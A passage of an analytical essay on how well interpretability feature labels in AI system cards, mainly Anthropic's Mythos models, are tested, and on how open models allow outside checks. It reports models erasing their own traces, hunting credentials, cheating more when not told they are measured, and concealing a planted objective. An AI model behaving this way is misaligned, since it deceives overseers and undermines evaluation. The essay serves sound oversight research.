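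Labels may also go out of date during training. Anthropic found that the causal effects of features often changed over post-training. Since the company trained its autoencoder on one snapshot and ran these analyses on various early versions of the model, a label that correctly describes the effect of steering at one stage may be wrong at another. The company warns that the behaviour it illustrates may not represent the final model.

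The best-controlled steering test examined the model's awareness of being evaluated. The researchers used contrasting prompts to build three directions, for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They suppressed each direction in turn and compared the results with those from directions built from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse by users, and the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. The misbehaviour rate remained below that of the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. This is decent evidence that awareness of tests makes the model behave somewhat better, but the test used no labelled features, so it doesn't show whether "strategic manipulation" is a good label.

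To measure how common such awareness is, the company used the verbalizer on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. It found awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Results from a separate probe matched these judgements only weakly. The company also applied the same kind of reading to 465 transcripts from its own use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns.

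| Claim in the Mythos Preview card | What the card gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A feature stands for the named concept | Text that activates the feature most strongly; the output tokens it promotes | Weak or random examples; precision; recall |
| Flagged features help find misconduct | The 99th-percentile cut; the filtering steps; three episodes | Number of features; details of the calibration set; numbers flagged and discarded; misconduct rate without a flag |
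| The model represents its own rule-breaking | Transcript excerpts with features marked; verbalizer descriptions | How often the same features are active in harmless work |
| "Unsafe and risky code" affects behaviour | Rates of hunting and refusal at several strengths, with 95% intervals, for one session | The same test with unrelated features; results from other settings that the text mentions |
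| Awareness of tests affects behaviour | Three directions; irrelevant controls; steering strength; 95% intervals | A test on the final version |

### From named features to scores

The card for Opus 4.6, published before Mythos Preview's, had already described steering against awareness of being evaluated. The cards after Mythos Preview's also drew on model internals. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a card for Opus 4.8, a model it judged less capable than Mythos Preview. According to the summary of the later Mythos 5 card, both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated that they didn't always put into words.

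The same summary makes a stronger claim about misconduct than the Mythos Preview card did. Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. For the credential hunt in Mythos Preview, the company had found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong. Mythos 5 is a different model and the evidence may have been stronger, but the summary gives no feature, example or error rate for its claim about what the model knows.

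By November 2026, the system card for Mythos 5.2 reported scores for whole sets of transcripts. The forum writer cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for a given internal state. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts connect the state to a concrete choice the model makes. Among Mythos 5.2's transcripts, 43% scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

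This reporting is fuller in that it gives a rate over all the transcripts, not just a few well-chosen episodes, and lets readers compare models. But it gives less information about how awareness changes the model's behaviour. cheema complains that the card includes little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect, which the steering tests on Mythos Preview had at least attempted. The scores don't provide such an estimate, because they don't come from intervening on the model.

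### How commentators repeated the labels

Outside coverage soon repeated the labels. TechRadar used one in a headline, *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos*, and reported hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of "interactions". That figure is the share of turns in simulated audits, after filtering, and it includes awareness that the model expressed openly. The website Failure First gave a figure of about 29% of transcripts, which probably comes from the same audits, because the system card's count by conversation branch shows no unspoken awareness in 71.3% of branches. Neither figure describes ordinary use, for which the rate in Anthropic's own sessions was roughly 0.3% of turns.

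*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a policy analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, stays closer to the source. It attributes the concealment and manipulation features to Anthropic's tools and says that the incidents involved earlier versions of the model. The newsletter writer kenhuangus also mentions the early versions, but claims that white-box analysis "confirmed what the behavior implied". "Confirmed" is too strong because readers have no error rates for the features.

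Another newsletter writer, akulakov, reports that the features were active "while the chain-of-thought was clean", referring to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But his account of the database incident quotes the model's remark about a "tight but not implausibly tight" interval. His report makes the labels seem like the only evidence of concealment, although in that case the model had almost written outright that it was concealing something.

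### How much proof a release decision needs

A wrong label in a research paper can mislead other researchers until somebody corrects it. If a wrong label in a system card helps get a dangerous model released, the harm may come before the correction. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence for labels in system cards, but how much more depends on what the label is for.

Suppose reviewers think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency to deceive, and won't release it unless that chance falls below 1%. They watch a "deception" feature throughout testing. Let $r$ be the chance that the feature raises an alarm if the tendency exists, and $f$ the chance that it does so if the tendency doesn't exist. An alarm multiplies the odds of the tendency by $r/f$, and no alarm multiplies them by $(1-r)/(1-f)$.

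With $r$ at 10% and $f$ at 1%, the absence of an alarm lowers the reviewers' estimate only from 5% to about 4.6%. Getting it below 1% would require an $r$ above about 81%. But an alarm from the same poor detector would raise the estimate from 5% to about 34%, which is ample reason to pause and investigate. The increase is this large only because false alarms are rare. If $f$ were 18%, as it could be with 20 independent features, and $r$ were 25%, an alarm would raise the estimate only to about 7%.

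So a label needs much better recall to justify a release than to prompt an investigation. Most of the uses in the Mythos Preview card are to prompt an investigation. A feature flags a transcript, somebody reads it, and a false alarm mostly wastes the reader's time. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had turned up, and a label can help with that without meeting the standard for a release.

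A developer could also reply that the labels only corroborate what the model visibly does. This is largely right for the cover-ups, because the model would still have written code that erased its own traces even if every feature label in those figures were wrong. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) likewise lists interpretability as one of several sources Anthropic uses, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

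Corroboration is weaker, though, when the two kinds of evidence aren't independent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single token could have a couple of hundred active features. If Mythos Preview is at all similar, an analyst who already knows that a transcript shows a cover-up can search a great many active features for one with a suitable name. The card doesn't list the other features that were active at the same moments. Labels for the active features would provide much better support if they came from someone who hadn't seen the transcript.

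The reply is also weakest where behaviour is least informative. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models' awareness of evaluation could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment suggesting that this worry is real for the newest model. Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, was given a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, good behaviour in tests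 is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and developers have to rely more on what they find inside the model.

Anthropic updates its case for each release, which makes it easy to reuse old evidence. For Mythos 5.2, it assessed alignment risk mainly by arguing from what had changed since earlier models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi likes this format but fears that people will keep relying on arguments that are no longer credible, because reviewers can dismiss each small change. Feature labels are especially vulnerable to this problem. Their causal effects often shifted within the training of a single model, so a label that passed its tests on Mythos Preview would have to pass them again on Mythos 5.2.

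## The case that only open models allow a real check

Only Anthropic could repeat those tests on Mythos 5.2, and outsiders would hear of a failure only if the company reported it. People who think a label needs an independent test see this as the main problem with every label on a closed model. They regard such a label as testimony, since anyone who believes it does so because of who made it.

Even if Anthropic is honest, a real check must be able to show that its claims are wrong, and that requires evidence Anthropic didn't select. Every passage in Anthropic's browser came through the company's pipeline, which chose the text, ran the model and marked the active tokens. Even the outside reader who found fault with the bridge label had only Anthropic's ratings to compare it with. If a bug had dropped half of the weak activations before the rating began, the label would have looked better and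 readers would have had no way to notice. Careful teams make such mistakes. OpenAI's 2023 paper on neuron labels thanks a helper for checking its code and "noticing tokenization concerns".

Readers of Anthropic's work sometimes admit that they are taking its word. The LessWrong post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* reviews the evidence for the code-error feature and finds it highly suggestive but not conclusive. Its writer says he would run additional tests, "which presumably they did run". He may well be right that Anthropic ran them, but he has no way to check.

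The feature itself is private too. A neuron is part of the model, but Tian and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's feature is a learned approximation of something in it. Two researchers who disagree about a feature therefore need the same dictionary of features as well as the same model, or they may be arguing about different directions. The feature numbers in Anthropic's browser refer to dictionaries that only Anthropic has.

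### What the open releases contain

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models, in August 2024. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that several earlier dictionaries for modern models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, came from proprietary models, which made it harder for other researchers to build on them.

The release covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and three of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B. In each layer of the two smaller models, the researchers recorded activations at three places: the output of the attention heads, the output of the neurons that follow them, and the running total that the layer passes on. They trained dictionaries of two sizes for each place, which makes 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 dictionaries for the 2B model and 252 for the 9B model. With extra dictionaries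 for selected layers, including the three in the 27B model, the main release has more than 400 dictionaries and over 30 million features, though the researchers think many of the features overlap. Each dictionary has between about 16,000 and about a million features. Most come in several versions that allow more or fewer features to be active at once, and the total including all versions is over 2,000.

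Few outsiders could have made these dictionaries. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Anyone can now download the dictionaries and reuse them. The researchers also reported some of the dictionaries' weaknesses. For example, the dictionaries did worse on a multilingual collection from the European Parliament than on any other kind of text the researchers compared.

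Google's own work on labels was much narrower. The paper repeats results from an earlier study in which human raters judged how interpretable features were, and a language model wrote explanations and predicted activations from them. That study compared three autoencoder designs, using dictionaries of 131,000 features at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and found little difference between them. So for most of the 30 million features, Google offers no tested label, only the materials for making one. Lieberum and colleagues call what a dictionary learns a "latent" rather than a "feature", to distinguish it from the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. They list whether sparse autoencoders find the "true" concepts at all as an open problem.

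Google followed this with Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 covers the full Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release combines sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which are similar networks that learn to predict a block of neurons' output from its input. Researchers can use the two together to trace how features lead to the model's behaviour.

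Outsiders can also label a model whose developer has released only the weights. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes how the startup trained its own dictionary on Meta's Llama-3-8B and labelled it automatically. Goodfire found that training on a large collection of chat conversations, the kind of text Anthropic's browser leaves out, gave the best features for chat. Alibaba's release of the Qwen weights later let a Goodfire researcher audit the neurons of Qwen3-32B in the same way, without asking for access.

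Most people who want to look at features in open models use Neuronpedia. A typical page gives the size of the dictionary, the layer it reads and the source of the examples. On one page, the source is 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from a named public collection. A typical page also lists the words that the feature makes more or less likely. The site has tools for steering and for downloading data in bulk, and a button for generating a new label with a language model.

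One feature of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia has two machine-written labels. GPT-3.5 labelled it "neural network related terms or acronyms", and GPT-4o-mini labelled it "occurrences of the prefix 'Ne.'" An outsider can find good evidence for choosing between them before running any text. The dictionary appears to use activations from before the model's first layer, when the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens. A feature at that point can depend only on a single token and its position, so it couldn't respond to the topic of neural networks. The second label is therefore more likely to be right, and running a few dozen passages through the model would probably be enough to confirm or reject it.

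### Relabelling one feature

Tian and colleagues illustrate their tests with a feature that is active on text about watermelons. They worked mainly on a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. An outsider who found such a feature labeled "watermelon" might suspect that it stands for summer fruit in general.

An outsider can download an open model and its feature dictionary, run text she chooses, and record a feature's strength on every token. Tian and colleagues used 2 million tokens. If the feature is active on 1 token in 100,000, that gives only about 20 activations, so she would do better with 20 million tokens, which would give about 200. She then counts the activations, weak and strong, in each band of strength. Anthropic's browser leaves out these counts, which she can use as weights to estimate the label's precision over all the feature's activations.

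If the weak activations include peaches and cantaloupes, she has reason to propose "summer fruit" as a rival label. She then tests both labels on held-out text, which wasn't used to write either one. For precision, she draws a new random sample of activations and has a judge who can't see their strengths decide whether each passage fits each label. For recall, she chooses passages about watermelons and other summer fruit without consulting the feature, then checks how many activate it.

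The most useful passages are those on which the two labels disagree, such as a recipe for peach jam. If the labels were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance that "summer fruit" would be right on at least 9 out of 10 would be

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1.1\%$$

So ten well-chosen passages can provide much of the evidence needed to choose between two labels, but a hundred badly chosen ones, all about watermelons, would provide none.

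Next she steers the model by raising the feature to strengths that it reaches on ordinary text. She checks whether the model starts to mention peaches as well as watermelons, and does the same with a few unrelated features for comparison. Finally, she publishes the rival label with her passages and code, so that anyone who thinks she chose unfair text can try other text.

A researcher can also repeat the whole procedure on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the original model worked nearly as well on the chat version as dictionaries made for it, judged by how little they disturbed the model's predictions. An outsider can therefore test whether a label still holds after post-training, which readers of Anthropic's system cards can't do.

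| Step | What happens with a Claude feature |
|---|---|
| Run new text | An outsider can send the text but gets back only Claude's reply |
| Collect activations at every strength | Fails. For Claude 3 Sonnet there are published samples, without the counts |
| Write a rival label | Works wherever the developer has published enough passages |
| Score both labels on held-out text | Fails, because nobody outside can tell whether the feature is active |
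| Steer | Fails, apart from the one feature that the public could try in Golden Gate Claude |
| Publish | Works, but readers can't test the rival label either |

Outsiders can easily propose a rival label for a feature in an open or closed model, but they can't check it without the other steps. Someone who thinks that Claude's "secrecy" feature really stands for discretion can say so and give reasons, but then both sides have to wait for Anthropic to test the label.

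### OpenAI's labels meet outside tests

The clearest case of outsiders testing a developer's labels involves GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the model's 307,200 neurons and published the labels with its data, a viewer and the code for writing and scoring labels. Anyone could already download GPT-2 XL.

OpenAI acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. The Decoder reported that the method worked worse on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. But about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of their neurons' strongest activity. A reader who trusted OpenAI would have discounted most of the labels and relied on these.

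Huang and colleagues drew 300 labels at random from this top group. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence containing each one. They then checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

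On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels (recall), and only 50% of the examples that activated them fitted the label (precision). A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not on Thursday in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The labels carried some information. They averaged 0.56 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But OpenAI's score didn't help identify the better labels, since its correlation with F1 among the 300 was −0.1. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because all 300 had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

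OpenAI could fairly object that Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero, while OpenAI's score depended mainly on strong activity. A higher cut-off would probably improve precision, as it did for the Arabic feature, though it could only lower recall. Because the model, the labels and the method are all public, anyone who thinks the cut-off is unfair can rerun the test with a different one.

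The labels did worse on the causal test. Huang and colleagues explain the test with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, record a neuron's value, and give the neuron that value when the model runs on the original prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. The concepts in these tasks appear in about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels.

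Researchers swapped whole groups of neurons, starting with those that had the best-scoring labels for the concept. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons did. Only the labels about numbers did better than random. Swapping neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the relevant words changed the answer much more often than swapping either group, which shows that there was an effect to find. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect.

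Huang and colleagues found no task on which a single neuron changed the answer, so some of the failure may come from treating neurons as the unit rather than from the wording of the labels. They raise this possibility themselves and warn against extending their results directly to other kinds of model. Even so, the case is good evidence for the open-model view. OpenAI had warned about most of its labels, but only an outside test showed how often the best ones were wrong. If GPT-2 XL had been closed, outsiders would have had only a score of 0.8 to judge those labels by.

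### The same neurons in 2026

The next challenge came from Nick Cammarata, who helped make the labels at OpenAI and had the initial idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons. He has since moved to Goodfire, and on 15 October 2026 he published an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers think. According to Hindustan Times, he interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

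The sample of 500 neurons is big enough, since the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The neurons haven't changed since 2023, so the whole difference must come from changes in the people and tools used to interpret them and in what counts as success.

Cammarata now works with far stronger AI tools than the GPT-4 of 2023. The newspaper doesn't give the criterion behind the 1.7%, but it can't have been a score of at least 0.8, because 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons, three times as many as reached that score. In any case, interpreting a neuron means finding an explanation that works, while the 70% counts neurons judged to have one main meaning. A neuron can have a main meaning and still fail the kind of test that Huang and colleagues ran.

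In Cammarata's own example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and treats such additions as offshoots of one meaning. In a strict test of the label "iy", activity on "do it yourself" would count as an error. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead treats the text that activates a neuron as a mixture of one or more groups and looks for the best label for each group, so the same neuron might get two or three labels. The activations are the same under all these descriptions, and only the rule for counting differs.

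The essay also gives a higher figure that is even harder to compare. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole seems to be either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's activity. If so, a neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two poles with one main job each. The blogger Zvi, who calls the work solid but in some ways overstated, says it doesn't show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

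Cammarata's best example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model. It is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now reads it as a detector of V shapes. This is a proper rival label because it makes new predictions that could fail. As it predicts, the neuron is also active on fox faces and V-shaped flames, but not on a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that rounded shapes lower its activation. Nobody tried this label earlier, although anyone with the model could have.

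His argument also applies to the labels in Anthropic's system cards. He thinks "deception" is a useful first idea, but that the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure, which researchers can't know without looking. He expects it to be easier to map the whole network first, because each explanation then constrains the ones around it. An outsider with open weights can try this. The few labels a developer publishes for a closed model are too scattered to constrain one another much.

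*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately supports going back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as features from sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace the steps of a model's computation. If this holds widely, independent checks would be easier, since outsiders would need only the model, not a dictionary of features. But a sparse unit can still have more than one meaning, so the finding doesn't confirm Cammarata's percentages.

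Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its example neurons still seem to him to have more than one. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might play a quite different role when another neuron is also active, and neither neuron's label would show this.

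The worry about loose definitions is familiar from OpenAI's 2023 project, in which Leo Gao noticed that many explanations were too broad. Almost any neuron has one meaning if the description is broad enough, but the description then also covers a lot of text on which the neuron is inactive, which lowers its recall. Measuring recall as well as precision would do more to settle the argument than more debate about what counts as one meaning. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and anyone who has his labels for the 500 neurons can measure both on GPT-2 XL.

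### When nobody checks, or the checkers disagree

Open weights let people check labels, but nobody checks most of them. The Neuronpedia page with 24,576 passages has no comments, and no user has added the feature to a list. At the price Paulo and colleagues reported, machine-written labels for all 30 million Gemma Scope features would cost about $6,000. Checking each one for ten minutes would take people 5 million hours. A label on an open model may therefore be as untested as one on Claude.

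Some features are hard to test even with full access. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features from their million-feature dictionary and could keep only 2,061. The others activated too rarely in 2 million tokens, or often stopped activating when the researchers cut the passages down to a short stretch around the active token. More text would help with the rare features, but those that stopped activating probably depend on wider context, and a short label is unlikely to describe them well anyway.

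But checkers don't need to test all 30 million. Huang and colleagues learned a lot about OpenAI's method from 300 labels, because they could draw them at random. Someone who relies on one particular label can test that label alone. Developers who publish labels for an open model also have a reason to be careful, even if no outsider ever tests the labels, because they know one could. None of this applies to a closed model, no matter how many people want to check it.

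The other complaint is that checkers disagree. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions that different teams mapping the same AI reported different results. Teams that trained different dictionaries may be labelling different directions, and each could be right about its own. Disagreement about a single feature or neuron is more serious but easier to narrow down. Cammarata and Nanda can look at the same neuron on the same text and find that they disagree about the word "one". Outsiders who disagree about a closed model can't make that comparison.

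The claim that only open models allow a real check is too strong. A checker needs the activations on text she has chosen and the ability to steer the model. Releasing the weights gives both to everybody, but a developer could also give them to a few outsiders and keep the model closed. Open models also have a serious drawback, because the results of a careful test of a Gemma feature may not apply to Claude.

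## The case for judging labels by the behaviour they predict

A test on Claude itself avoids that drawback, and anyone with an account can watch what Claude does. Some people would therefore judge a label by whether it predicts the model's behaviour, since behaviour is what matters. If a "deception" label helps a reader predict when Claude will mislead someone, slightly wrong wording does little harm, and it's hard to see why the wording of a label that predicts nothing would matter.

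Developers already judge labels by behaviour. In the October 2024 steering study, Anthropic describes its first steering experiments as a way to verify its interpretations of features. Outsiders can only write prompts, so they need another way to derive a prediction from a label. A label applies only when its feature is active, and outsiders don't know when that is unless the developer tells them.

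Suppose a developer reports that a feature labelled "flattery" was active when its model praised a user's bad poem. A reader can predict that the praise will fade if the user no longer says the poem is their own, then send the model both versions of the prompt and compare the replies.

### What ordinary access gives

With ordinary access, she sends text and gets text back. She can send the same prompt 30 times, count how often the model praises the poem, then edit the prompt and count again. She has little control over how the model picks its words. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the October 2026 version of its programming interface (API) removed "temperature", the setting for how random the replies are, along with two similar settings.

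Some providers also return the probabilities of possible next tokens. Most did in 2024, according to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). These probabilities reveal a surprising amount about the model's last layer. The model ends its computation with a list of $D$ numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and scores each token $i$ by taking the dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with that token's own weights, $\mathbf{w}_i$. It then turns the scores into probabilities, and for any two tokens

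$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = (\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j) \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

Each such ratio is one linear measurement of $\mathbf{h}$. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that about $D$ of them are enough to recover $\mathbf{h}$, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. An outsider could still look for directions that track a concept, because the matrix is the same for every prompt and so any direction in the real activations matches some direction in the recovered ones.

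But the published labels describe features in earlier layers. Claude 3 Sonnet's features came from the middle layer, and UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes them as a rough map of the model's state halfway through its computation. Mythos Preview's came from about two-thirds of the way through. The remaining layers transform the activations further, and different intermediate states can lead to the same final state. So an outsider couldn't tell whether a labelled feature had been active, even from a full set of probabilities.

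### One day with Golden Gate Claude

For about 24 hours in May 2024, the public could see the effects of steering by talking to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had turned up the bridge feature. Examples in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* include a suggestion to spend $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and a love story about a car that longs to cross it. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the model "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it for names for a pet pelican, the first was "Golden Gate", and the recipe it gave him for chocolate-covered pretzels included bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater.

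This was a real test of the label's causal claim, because the users chose the questions. They could confirm that Anthropic had changed something that made Claude bring up the bridge where it didn't belong. They could also test the label's wording to a limited extent. If the feature stood for San Francisco in general, steering should also have produced cable cars and Alcatraz. Willison's recipe has fog, an orange bridge and pedestrians but no other landmark, though one recipe isn't enough to rule out the broader meaning.

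Users had to trust Anthropic's account of what it had changed. The company stressed that it had used neither hidden instructions nor extra training, but a model told to keep mentioning the bridge might have given similar replies.

The demonstration gave outsiders no evidence about precision or recall. Both depend on which text activates the feature, but Anthropic kept this feature turned up regardless of what the user typed. The steered model could still have produced the same responses if the feature normally failed to activate on nine out of ten mentions of the bridge, or if it activated on every bridge.

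Outsiders can no longer run even ordinary behavioural tests on Claude 3 Sonnet through Anthropic's own platforms. The company retired the model on 21 July 2025, 14 months after publishing the labels, though some cloud partners set their own retirement dates. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, the source of the emotion directions, on 30 November 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again eventually.

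### Why behaviour identifies a label weakly

Even with a model that is still available, a successful prediction may say little about the label. Take the "flattery" feature again, and suppose that a rival label is "encouraging beginners". Both labels suggest that the praise will fade when the user stops claiming the poem as her own. Say the published label gives this a probability of 0.8 and the rival gives it 0.7. If the praise does fade, the odds in favour of the published label go up by a factor of

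$$\frac{0.8}{0.7} \approx 1.14$$

A reader who started out undecided would now put the published label at about 53%. If the praise doesn't fade, the odds fall by a third, since 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67, so one failure cancels about three successes. If the published label is right, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.026$$

per trial. Getting from even odds to 95% confidence takes a rise of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, or roughly 114 independent trials. Sending the same poem 114 times wouldn't count, because she needs to know what happens with different poems.

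She also guessed the 0.8 and 0.7, since neither label comes with a number. If the praise fades for 75% of poems, the evidence will hardly favour either label, however many poems she tries.

She can do much better with a prompt on which the labels disagree. Suppose the user claims to be a famous poet and to have written the bad poem. "Flattery" might predict continued praise with a probability of 0.8, and "encouraging beginners" with a probability of 0.1. Each trial in which the praise continued would then multiply the odds in favour of "flattery" by eight, and two or three trials would usually be enough.

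That settles which description fits the model's behaviour, but the feature may not be what produces that behaviour. The model could flatter famous poets because of other features, while the labelled feature responds to rhyme. Every prediction would then come true even though the label was wrong. A prediction might also fail when the label is correct, because the feature has too little influence on the reply. Steering the feature could expose either problem, but prompts test the model as a whole.

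### Looking for a planted objective

A model may also hide the behaviour a tester wants to see. In March 2025, Anthropic reported on a game in which teams of researchers had to find an objective the company had planted in a version of Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the company trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that grade an AI's answers during training. It invented 52 biases for these graders, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate even where it doesn't belong, and taught the model about them. Then it trained the model to conceal the objective when asked about it.

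Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth had only API access and failed despite extensive efforts.

The result doesn't show how much feature labels helped. Researchers used sparse autoencoders, among other tools, on the model, but the successful teams also had training data, which might have revealed the objective by itself. There were also only four teams. If exactly one was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the API.

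The fourth team also had a harder job than someone who checks a published label, because it had to come up with the hypothesis. If somebody had told the team that the model put chocolate in recipes to please its graders, it could have asked for a few dozen recipes and counted how many included chocolate, though it might still have struggled to establish the motive. On this view, even an untested label can be useful because it gives outsiders a hypothesis to test.

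### Ten answers and a tool

To measure what internal tools add, researchers need to compare them with questioning on the same budget. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Pando*, using 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B, each fine-tuned to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. For example, a model might see ten facts about a car and recommend buying it only if it was new and cost less than a certain amount. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten facts.

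An investigating AI saw a model's answers on ten inputs and had to predict its answers on 90 others. In some conditions, it also got the output of one internal tool on the same ten inputs. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their true rule, a third to give a false explanation, and a third without explanations. The investigator could see these explanations only in a separate condition, where the researchers started the model's reply with its answer and the word "because" and let it continue.

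| What the investigator got besides the ten answers | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's continuation after "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Labelled sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The figures are average accuracies, with a margin of about two percentage points either way. The labelled features, which came from Gemma Scope, made no real difference. Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, the best was relevance patching, which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each fact affected the answer. It needs the model's internals but no feature labels. A simple program given only the ten answers and the fact that the rule was a decision tree scored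 77.1% on the models without explanations.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each tool's scores distinguished the facts a rule used from those it didn't use. Relevance patching scores did this fairly well, with an AUC above 0.79, while scores from sparse autoencoder features did no better than chance. The labelled features seem to have shown, for instance, that the input mentioned a price, but not whether the rule used it.

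This was a somewhat unfair test of feature labels. Google had trained the dictionaries before anyone planted the rules, so there was no reason for them to contain a feature for "new and cheap". Zhong and colleagues add that neat rules in a very small model differ greatly from real audits. They expect real audits to be harder, so the tools' failure here worries them.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

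Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects odd things that a model does on mostly real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find out why. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the investigating AI renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the old names had evidently caused it.

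The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they counted a claim as true only if the change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

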